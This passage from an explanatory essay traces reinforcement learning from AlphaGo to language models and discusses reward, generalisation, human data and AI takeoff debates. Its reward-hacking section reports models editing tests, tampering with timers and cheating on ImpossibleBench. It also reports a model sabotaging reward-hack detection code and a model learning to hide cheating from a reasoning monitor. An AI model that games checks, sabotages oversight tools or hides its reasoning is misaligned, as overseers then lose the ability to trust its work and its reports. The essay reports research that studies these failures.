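This evidence suggests that short RL runs mostly make a model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, and that longer runs on well-chosen problems can teach it to do new ones. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematical reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's RL stage used no human-labelled solutions, but the model started with much more prior knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did.

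### Reward hacking

In Go, the reward is exactly the goal, which is to win under the rules, however strange the moves. The nearest thing to a gap between the two was the scoring quirk that KataGo's first attacker exploited. The rewards used to train language models match their goals less closely. A test suite checks only a sample of what code should do, and a human rating measures what looks good to the rater.

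In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

Suppose a language model's honest attempts at a programming task pass the tests 20 percent of the time, and editing the tests always makes them pass. If the model edits the tests in 1 percent of its attempts, the average reward is 0.208. Edits score 0.792 above that, while honest attempts score an average of 0.008 below it. Training therefore makes editing more likely and honest work less likely, although nobody intended to reward editing.

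METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 in June 2025. In a set of AI research tasks, o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 percent. When the task was to speed up a program, for example, it sometimes altered the timer. In a broader set of software tasks, METR found only 8 cases in 1,087 runs. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

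Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure cheating more cleanly. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version based on real software projects. This figure measures how often the model chose passing the tests over following the instructions when it couldn't do both, not how often it cheats in everyday work, where honest solutions usually exist.

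When a model learns to cheat for reward, the larger concern is whether it will also misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations with no reward to gain. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

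The same experiments suggest that the spread depends on what cheating means in context. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model cheated in over 99 percent of cases, but other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers explain this by arguing that human text links cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also picks up the associated behaviour. A Go network isn't trained on text, so it has no such associations. The experiments show that spreading can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the documents and chose tasks that were easy to exploit.

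The simplest remedy is a reward that is harder to exploit. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit learned reward models during long training. It had no such rules for general requests, so it used the preference reward for those, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates. Lean is stricter because it rejects every invalid proof, though it would accept a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the legitimate tasks harder.

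Instructing models not to cheat has had mixed results. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on a task where it cheated often. On the simpler ImpossibleBench tasks, a prompt telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating rate from more than 85 percent to about 1 percent.

Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a second model caught 95 percent of hacks in programming tasks when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the actions. But when they changed the reward to also penalise reasoning about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

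These remedies mostly treat a habit after it has appeared. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. The aim is to find and remove the pressure that favours cheating, rather than penalise the cheating, which may teach the model to hide it.

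## Does the method extend beyond games?

Reinforcement learning already works outside games, since developers use it to train language models on mathematics and code. But a computer can check a proof or a program, just as it can check who won a game of Go. People disagree about whether learning from reward can produce general intelligence, including skill at tasks for which nobody has written a checker.

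### The case for reward

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gave the most ambitious answer with Singh and other colleagues in *Reward is enough* (2021). The paper proposes that perception, language, social skill and most other abilities associated with intelligence can arise because they help an agent earn reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff rivals that might steal them. Even with a goal as trivial as collecting round pebbles, an agent that received +1 for each one would do better if it understood tides, made tools, persuaded people to help and eventually founded a pebble-collecting company.

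Silver and his co-authors use Go as their main example from AI. Earlier programmers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own technique, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together from a single reward for winning, along with skills that nobody had managed to formalise, such as balancing territory against influence. Silver and his co-authors argue that richer environments would produce a wider range of abilities in the same way.

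Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis of *Reward is enough* is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and comes without specific evidence. His objection is fair to the general hypothesis, because almost any ability can be described after the fact as serving some reward. A McGill University lecture on the paper calls it a thought experiment. But the paper also makes a prediction that could turn out false, which is that powerful RL agents in complex environments will, in practice, develop general intelligence. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they admit that it is possible to construct environments in which learning fails.

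Four years later, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) described how such agents might work. They would keep learning for months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. They would act through computers and laboratory instruments as well as dialogue, earn rewards from the measured consequences of their actions, and reason in ways that need not copy human thought. Silver and Sutton expect this to matter because human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and because it doesn't contain what people have yet to discover, such as new theorems.

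Silver and Sutton write that RL systems mastered closed problems with one exact reward but "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. Researchers largely turned to language models because they offered far more breadth. In doing so, they think, the field gave up AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself, and they want systems that combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

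### Silver's company and Hassabis's alternative

Silver is now testing this idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded in November 2025. Fortune (2026) found from company records that he became a director the following January. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The British state also invested, through a body called Sovereign AI.

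The plan goes further than the 2025 essay. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia, the venture capital firm that co-led the round, describes a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no human data. It would learn everything from basic motor skills to scientific discoveries through its own actions. Constantin (2026) writes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that those actions would take place in simulated worlds. Silver leaves out human data because he thinks language models only recombine what people have already written.

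*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September the company named six more cofounders, four of them from DeepMind. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, including Wojciech Czarnecki, whose spinning-top study tried to explain why self-play works. Constantin noted that the company still had no product, and neither Constantin nor Kahn mentions an experimental result. So far, Ineffable provides evidence of what investors think of Silver's record, but little evidence about whether the plan works.

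In his March 2026 retrospective, Demis Hassabis, who still runs DeepMind, describes its scientific programs as impressive but highly specialised. He expects artificial general intelligence to need AlphaGo's search and planning combined with specialised tools and world models, which predict how an environment will change. A general model could, for example, use DeepMind's AlphaFold as one of those tools to predict a protein's structure. The world models would come from Gemini, which learned from human text, images and video, so his approach keeps the human data that Ineffable leaves out.

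He also thinks true invention will take more than AlphaGo had. Move 37 was a new idea within a game people had designed. An artificial general intelligence should be able to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

### What made Go convenient

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the best-known reasons for caution in his 2017 essay *AlphaGo, in Context*. He listed seven properties of Go that AlphaGo had exploited, and contrasted the game with the task of picking goods from a warehouse shelf with a robot arm. The table applies his list to both, and to formal proof, where RL has since succeeded.

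| Property | Go | Formal proof | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action always has the same effect | yes | yes | no |
| Nothing relevant is hidden | yes | yes | no |
| Actions are separate and distinct | yes | yes | no |
| A perfect simulator exists | yes | yes | no |
| Each attempt is short | yes | sometimes | yes |
| Scoring is clear and fast | yes | yes | no |
| People have left many examples | yes | some | few |

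Formal proof has nearly all the features that make Go convenient for reinforcement learning. Success there shows that the method isn't limited to board games, but it is weak evidence about whether the method would work in the warehouse.

In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy still called reinforcement learning terrible because a long attempt earns only one number at the end, though he considered it better than what came before. A month later, he argued that AI will most quickly automate tasks whose results a machine can verify. This fits the record so far, and it makes finding reward signals the first obstacle to extending the method to a broader range of tasks.

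### Where the rewards would come from

Misha Laskin worked on reward models for Gemini before co-founding the AI company Reflection with Ioannis Antonoglou, an AlphaGo engineer. He told Sequoia Capital that reinforcement learning "works like magic" when the reward is as clear as it is in Go, but he said that in most real situations it is hard even to tell whether a complex task is complete.

Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of things to measure, such as exam results, energy use, profits and heart rates. They call a reward grounded if it reflects what happened after the agent acted. For example, a reward for a cake recipe is grounded if it comes from people who ate the cake and reported that it was good, while an expert's approval from reading the recipe is a prejudgement. Experts can't reward an idea whose merit they fail to see, so training on their judgement limits what the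 agent can discover.

A measurement can still improve without the user's goal being met. Suppose a health assistant earns reward when its user's resting heart rate falls. Exercise lowers it, but so do beta blockers, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Silver and Sutton propose a second network that selects and weights several measurements to suit the user's request, and changes its weights when the user is dissatisfied. If the assistant recommended pills to someone who wanted to get fit, the network would correct the reward in response to the user's complaint.

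That would work for mistakes that the user notices in time. It would work less well for harm that appears years later, or for an assistant that has learned to keep its user satisfied without making them healthier, which is an indirect form of reward hacking. The personal blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. Silver and Sutton concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

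In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to the 2021 paper, Peter Vamplew and co-authors object to using a single number as the reward and argue for agents that keep separate scores for separate objectives. Suppose a research agent can choose among three plans, each rated from 0 to 10 for speed and for safety. Plan A gets 10 and 0, plan B gets 0 and 10, and plan C gets 4 and 4. Most people would want plan C. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two ratings, A or B always scores at least 5 and C always scores 4, so no choice of weights makes the agent pick C.

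A different formula can make the single number work. If the reward is the lower of the two ratings, C scores 4 and the others score 0. Silver and colleagues were therefore right that one number can express many kinds of trade-off. But the designer must know the right formula before training, and an agent that has kept only the total can't easily adjust when people change their minds about safety. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) make this objection on safety grounds in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Silver and Sutton's adaptable reward function partly addresses it by keeping the separate measurements and letting the user change how they combine, although the agent still learns from one number at a time.

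Developers have meanwhile found a compromise for questions that have no simple check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a language model on such questions in medicine and science. A second model compared each answer with a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. This worked better on a medical test than having the second model give one overall grade. So RL can extend to subjects without a definite right answer. By Silver and Sutton's standard, however, these rewards are still prejudgements, because they reflect what a good answer should contain rather than measured results such as whether a patient recovered.

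Hassabis's challenge of inventing a game shows that this problem is far from solved. One could score a game's depth by counting the levels of skill between a beginner and the strongest program. But finding out whether people would consider the game elegant enough to study for centuries would take too long to provide a reward during training.

A fair test would train two copies of a model to give fitness advice, for example, one on experts' ratings of the advice and the other on its measured effects. Silver and Sutton would have strong support if the second copy's users were healthier after a year than the first's, by measures that weren't part of the reward. The critics would have strong support if the designers had to keep revising the reward to stop the model from exploiting it.

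### What replaces the simulator

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. If a fitness plan takes a month to show results, running that many trials would take about 41 years with 10,000 people and five months with a million. A company with a very popular product could therefore gather experience quickly if its users agreed to be experimented on. For slower or more dangerous tasks, having more users helps less. Silver and Sutton note that even an AI-designed drug needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and they think this may naturally slow progress.

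The obvious way around the problem is to practise in a simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. Nobody could model friction and the cube's behaviour exactly, so the team varied such properties at random. The network had to learn to work under a range of conditions that might include the real ones. The physical hand completed 60 percent of moderately scrambled cubes and 20 percent of the hardest. A conventional algorithm, not the trained network, worked out which faces to turn.

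The method works better when the simulator is more accurate. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a simulator to train a controller for a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets, and the controller worked on the real machine without further training. The simulator was accurate because physicists already had good equations for how the plasma responds, but nobody has such equations for a hospital ward or a negotiation.

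The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks current methods can't match even the dexterity of human hands. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because the videos leave out touch, and a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. The same objection applies to training robots in a simulated world whose designers don't know how to model touch.

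A system can also learn its own simulator, as MuZero did. The simulator's errors accumulate, which is a harder problem outside games. A model that predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time would get a 200-step sequence entirely right only 13 percent of the time. MuZero could keep correcting its model against real games, which are easy to play in large numbers. An agent in the physical world would have to correct its model with far less experience.

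Silver and Sutton wrote the 2025 essay together but now seem to be taking different approaches. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need continual updating, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Ineffable's simulated worlds could be only a first stage before real experience. But if Sutton is right, an agent that has learned all it can from a simulation will still have much to learn outside it.

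Patel asked Beren Millidge for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge's default answer was that a gap between simulation and reality would persist. AI would then excel at everything people had turned into a benchmark or a training environment, but at little else. He considers this outcome unlikely.

Most people would change their minds if a robot trained mainly in simulation could do a wide range of household jobs in homes its designers had never seen, including jobs with objects and materials they hadn't modeled. Success at another task that equations already describe well would be weak evidence.

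### Whether skill carries over to new tasks

An agent that could transfer what it learned to untrained tasks wouldn't need a reward and a simulator for each one. AlphaZero doesn't transfer in this way, since its chess network can't play Go. Brooks warned in 2017 that people routinely overlook this limit, inferring competence from performance. When a person correctly describes a photograph as showing people playing Frisbee, we assume that the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee can fly and whether one can eat it. A program that produced the same caption might be unable to answer either question.

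Silver and colleagues would reply that AlphaZero did not need to generalise, because its environment never changed. They define generalisation as earning reward throughout a long life in one complex world. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day and may face injury or drought, so it has to apply past experience to new circumstances. On this view, an agent should learn to generalise once its environment is varied enough to require it.

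DeepMind tested something close to this in 2021. Its Open-Ended Learning Team, which included Czarnecki, now at Ineffable, trained agents on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated three-dimensional worlds, with goals such as finding an object or keeping it from another player. The agents then made progress on games they hadn't trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. This work is the best precedent for Ineffable's plan, but the new games used the same bodies, physics and few kinds of object as the old ones, so the agents had learned to handle new combinations of things they already knew.

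Language models transfer skills more widely, and training them with rewards can improve abilities beyond the task they train on. Training on code improved Absolute Zero's mathematics, and self-play at poker gave a smaller benefit. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copy trained with RL generally kept or improved its abilities in other subjects, while the copy trained on worked solutions often lost some of them.

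These results don't show that reward produced the generality, though, because every model was first trained on a vast amount of human text. Language models could already answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees before anyone trained them with RL on mathematics. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Laskin likewise credits language models with the generality and reinforcement learning with the capability. If that is right, pretraining, not RL, solved much of the transfer problem that AlphaZero had, and RL builds on the result.

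Researchers still disagree about how far the transfer reaches. Millidge told Patel that researchers already see RL generalise in practice. In the same conversation, John Schulman described a pattern that fits Brooks's warning better. A new model amazes people, some declare that general intelligence has arrived, and after about a month of use it starts to seem dumb. The weaknesses people find limit what the model can do, even if it writes far more code than any person. Schulman also thinks each new model catches up with humans in some of the areas where its predecessor was weak.

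Most published tests can't settle this because the new tasks resemble the training tasks and developers seldom disclose everything a model has practised. Researchers would need to train a model with RL on one family of tasks, measure its improvement on increasingly different families, and compare it with a copy that received the same amount of extra pretraining instead. If the RL model kept its advantage on very different tasks, such as running a small business after training only on mathematics, Brooks's distinction would be much less convincing. If the advantage shrank quickly as the tasks became less similar, developers would have to build a training environment for nearly every skill they wanted a model to have.

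### Whether human data helps or holds a system back

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that rewards contain too little information to be the main source of learning. In a 2016 talk, he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning to predict the world from raw observation is the cake, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He estimated that a reward supplies a few bits once in a while, whereas predicting video can supply millions of bits per example.

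The result of a Go game carries at most one bit of information, so the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run yielded at most about 0.6 megabytes of reward. The network they trained had roughly 23 million weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored answers. Even if each of the 14.8 trillion tokens in its pretraining carried only one bit, pretraining supplied nearly three million times as much information as those scores.

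But AlphaGo Zero still became superhuman, because its search also supplied a training target for every move. Silver and colleagues argue more generally that an agent can learn by predicting its observations and by watching others, as long as this helps it earn reward later. That leaves them closer to LeCun than his cake analogy suggests, and both camps' plans now centre on world models. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs to build them. He wants the system to plan directly with its model and to use reinforcement learning mainly to correct the model when a plan goes wrong.

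Neither side of that argument requires human data. A system can learn to predict a robot's own camera feed, and the case against relying on people is that a system learns their mistakes along with their knowledge. Silver and Sutton imagine training a system to copy human reasoning from a thousand years ago, which would have led it to explain physical problems in terms of gods. People moved past such ideas by testing them against the world, which a system limited to human answers couldn't do.

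This is a good argument against imitation alone, but it doesn't follow that a system should start without human knowledge. The scientists who corrected old ideas had first learned them from their teachers. AlphaProof similarly began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more. Silver and Sutton reasonably present it as an early success of learning from experience, but it is also an example of human data giving a system its start.

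Hassabis also cites AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's coding agent. Language models pretrained on human text and code propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the models then build on the best versions. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the discovery came from search, not from reinforcement learning. This result counts against the idea that a model trained on human writing can only recombine what people already know, unless recombination includes finding things that mathematicians had missed.

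Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo in support of the opposite view. They write that removing human data and learning purely through self-play raised its rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Their comparison leaves out AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and made most of that gain.

More complex games give mixed evidence. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games of StarCraft II, and its developers found that a version without human data was far weaker. Random play almost never finds a sensible strategy when a game lasts thousands of steps. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned without human games and beat the world champions in 2019, but its designers helped it by adding rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold. Several of AlphaStar's creators are now trying to do without human data in worlds where programs are supposed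 to learn much more than in StarCraft II.

Language may be the hardest case for this method. Agents that benefit from communicating could invent a language, as *Reward is enough* would predict, but nothing would make it English. To learn English through experience, they would need English speakers to talk to, and people are too few and too slow for billions of practice conversations. Simulated speakers would solve that problem, but the only convincing ones are language models, which are trained on human text, so the agents would still depend on human data.

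Sutton has recently described a role for both sources. He told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Others put the figure higher, and The Decoder reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect a lot from language models.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two agents the same network, environment, rewards and total computation, but pretraining only one of them on human data. The pretrained agent would almost certainly lead at first. If the other overtook it and kept pulling ahead, that would mean human data limits how capable an agent can become. If it never caught up, or caught up only in games, human data would be too useful to give up. Ineffable plans to train agents without human data, and the large AI companies already train agents that start with it, though in different environments and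 with different budgets. If an Ineffable agent made a scientific discovery without having learned from people, that would be remarkable however it compared with pretrained agents. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent's training environments might have been too limited.

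## What AlphaGo's rapid rise says about AI passing human level

Even if reinforcement learning can produce general ability, people disagree about how quickly AI would pass human level and how far beyond it would go. People cite AlphaGo in this debate because it improved so quickly. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, and two years later AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 2,300 Elo points above his.

### What experts expected of Go

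In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that programs would need about ten more years to beat the best players. Accounts of AlphaGo often present his guess as the view of the whole field. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that a Go program would beat a professional rose from 30 percent before the Fan Hui match to 90 percent after it.

But nobody had surveyed experts systematically, and some of them expected the breakthrough sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about one year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, a computer poker researcher, predicted it would take at most five years. AlphaGo surprised several well-informed people, but experts had not agreed on when a program would reach that level.

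Ratings from a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran in 2015 give a rough idea of the trend. GnuGo, which used search methods from before 2006, was rated 431, and Crazy Stone was rated 1,929. If that gain took nine years, programs improved by about 166 points a year and at that rate would have reached Fan Hui's level around 2021. The table uses the same rate to convert each AlphaGo version's lead over Crazy Stone into years of progress.

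| Program | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone, in years |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine with one GPU | 2,181 | 1.5 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 7 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 11 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 18 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 20 |

Chess had no similar jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and finds none larger than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The most notable, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

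Hardware could account for most of AlphaGo's first jump. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs, and with one GPU its lead shrinks from seven years to a year and a half. This adjustment is uncertain, because Crazy Stone had no neural networks to run on GPUs and nobody knows how much stronger it would have been on a large cluster. Other programs were also improving quickly by adding neural networks. Facebook's program had only one or two developers, compared with 15 to 20 for AlphaGo, but it gained two or three amateur grades within a few months.

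AlphaGo Zero used far less hardware in matches than AlphaGo Lee, so match hardware doesn't explain its strength. Its training took an enormous amount of computation, but one company still moved computer Go about twenty years ahead of the old trend in two years. AlphaGo broke the trend partly because a large company started spending money on a problem that small teams had worked on before.

Over a longer period, progress looks much slower. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to superhuman play in 2017. They spent nearly all of that time below professional level. Human ability at Go covers a wide range, and AlphaGo rose quickly only through the top part of it.

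The choice of scale also affects how fast progress looks. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) points out that Elo ratings in chess rose in a straight line for decades while computer speed grew exponentially, and argues that exponential inputs can produce less-than-exponential gains. Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo represents exponential growth in quality. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so both descriptions fit the same data. Neither shows how useful a similar gain would be outside the game.

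### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought broad ability would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which no single project could assemble. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter more.

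Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate. People had spent centuries developing corner sequences and tactics and teaching them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this, and after three days of self-play it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and it came from one laboratory rather than a market of companies supplying the parts.

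Yudkowsky emphasised the speed of AlphaGo's rise. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind lost interest in the contest. He had expected such rapid gains mainly from an AI that improved itself, which AlphaGo did not do. He conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and specialised even for general AI, progress at a single game should not have been so fast.

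Part of this argument goes beyond the evidence. AlphaGo Zero showed that human Go knowledge was unnecessary, but not that it had held earlier versions back. DeepMind's lead was also temporary. After it published the method, outsiders built their own superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and KataGo.

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is an earlier example of how easily one can read too much into a few games. After AlphaGo's second win in Seoul, Yudkowsky suggested that a truly superhuman player might look evenly matched with its opponent to human observers until it won. When AlphaGo collapsed and lost game four, he added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated his point.

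### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more useful tool. Computer science already had simple, general methods that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, but these hadn't brought machines close to general intelligence. Most useful software combines many simple tools, and its developers spend most of their effort managing the resulting complexity. If general ability needs hundreds of tools, finding one more is little evidence of how many remain.

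He also agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but his question was whether one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. In an earlier reply on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepted that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference to one product, but argued that innovations this large are rare and that most value comes from many small improvements, a view compatible with a jump at Go.

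Hanson was right that success at one game is weak evidence about everything else, but he went too far in treating it as almost no evidence. The same basic design soon learned chess and shogi, and when one method replaces several specialised programs, we should lower our estimate of how many tools general ability needs, at least slightly.

He also said the most important evidence would be how complex the broadest capable systems turn out to be. Language models now provide some of that evidence. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote that much of the post could also be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a simple, standard network trained with a lot of computation had beaten more specialised systems. That fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than Hanson's. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the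 kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson had stressed and that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

Yudkowsky has since concluded that if simple systems keep improving just by growing larger, AI might pass human level in many areas before it can improve itself, and might stay for some time well above people but short of superintelligence. This conclusion makes an intelligence explosion less certain.

### Christiano's reading

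Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw AlphaGo Zero as an example of what he calls capability amplification. The network played better with search than without it, then learned to imitate that stronger play, and the cycle repeated.

Christiano hoped to use the same loop to keep powerful AI under control. A person could divide a hard question into parts, give each part to an AI assistant and combine the answers. A new assistant trained to imitate this whole process would be more capable than the last, and the person could use it to answer harder questions. If every step preserved what the person wanted, the final assistant might be both superhuman and safe. AlphaGo Zero shows that the loop can greatly increase ability when the rules determine the result of every game. But a Go program has no human intentions to preserve, so AlphaGo Zero doesn't test whether the loop would preserve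 them.

Christiano expects AI progress to be fast but fairly continuous, because when many well-funded groups compete to build something valuable, one of them will usually build a slightly worse version first. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* suggests that a jump at Go might therefore trouble Christiano more than Hanson, who regards Go as a narrow technology. But few people were competing seriously at Go in 2014, so a jump there is roughly what Christiano's reasoning would predict. A jump of the same size in today's crowded market for language models would be much harder for him to explain.

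### Cegłowski's doubts about the wider argument

In October 2016, between AlphaGo's match in Seoul and AlphaGo Zero, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk, published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), about the idea of an intelligence explosion. He set out six premises behind the idea: minds exist; they arise from ordinary physics; many kinds of mind are possible; computers can still get much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at computer speed; and it would want to improve itself.

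He accepted that nothing in physics caps intelligence at the human level. Machines could surpass human intelligence, as motorcycles surpass the cheetah's speed. But he doubted the last steps of the argument. He argued that successful AI came from feeding huge amounts of data to fairly simple networks, not from programs that rewrote themselves, and that having a brain doesn't enable a person to improve it by surgery. He also argued that children need years of contact with the world to become intelligent, and that a single mind cut off from civilisation can't do much.

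A year later, AlphaGo Zero weakened the point about data by generating its own training games. Its equivalent of a childhood took three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and very quickly. Cegłowski's point about childhood remains a serious objection wherever experience has to be gathered in real time. But his surgery analogy is weaker for AI than for people, because engineers can copy a network, change the copy and compare the two, and AI systems now help them do so.

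### Getting better at Go and getting better at making AI

AlphaGo Zero's training resembled self-improvement in that a stronger network produced better games, which trained a still stronger network. But the program did not get better at learning Go, because it could not change the learning rule, the size of the network or the 1,600 simulations per move, all of which DeepMind's researchers had chosen.

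AlphaGo Zero's gains also shrank as it trained. According to DeepMind's published timeline, it passed AlphaGo Lee by day 3, matched Master on day 21 and finished on day 40. It gained at most about 62 Elo points a day between days 3 and 21, and about 17 a day after that.

In recursive self-improvement, AI would improve the way AI is made. It might find a better learning rule or produce better training data, and the resulting system would then be better at finding the next improvement. Whether this would speed up without limit depends on two numbers. Suppose that the first doubling of AI capability takes a time T, that each doubling makes research *s* times as fast, and that each new doubling needs *h* times as much research as the last. The doublings then take

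T, T(h/s), T(h/s)², T(h/s)³, …

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Research speed-up per doubling, s | Extra difficulty per doubling, h | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | unlimited growth within 24 months |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | slowing growth |

In AlphaGo Zero's training, *s* was about 1, because a stronger network took just as long to play a game. We would expect gains to slow in such a loop, as AlphaGo Zero's did, and that slowdown is little evidence of how a loop with a larger *s* would behave.

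Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call the pattern in the first row hyperbolic growth. They note that in finite natural systems, friction typically slows this growth long before it becomes infinite, which gives an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when friction would significantly slow AI research. Progress that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would still matter a great deal.

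A game of Go has a clear winner, but no single score measures whether one AI is better than another. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that good substitutes exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu had objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them. Patel replies that improvements in learning tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, for example, but it also worked for images and much else. This is a good reply about past improvements, which people selected. But an automated researcher that runs millions of experiments against one measure would have far more opportunity to find changes that raise the score without improving anything else.

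**The cost of an experiment.** One of AlphaGo Zero's training games took about 80 seconds on one machine. Testing a new way to train a language model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a smaller, cheaper test may not predict what happens at full size. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally:

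rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, a hundred times as much labour speeds up progress only tenfold, and even that may be optimistic. If researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, extra labour adds much less than the formula implies, unless it also helps them choose better experiments or run them with less computing power.

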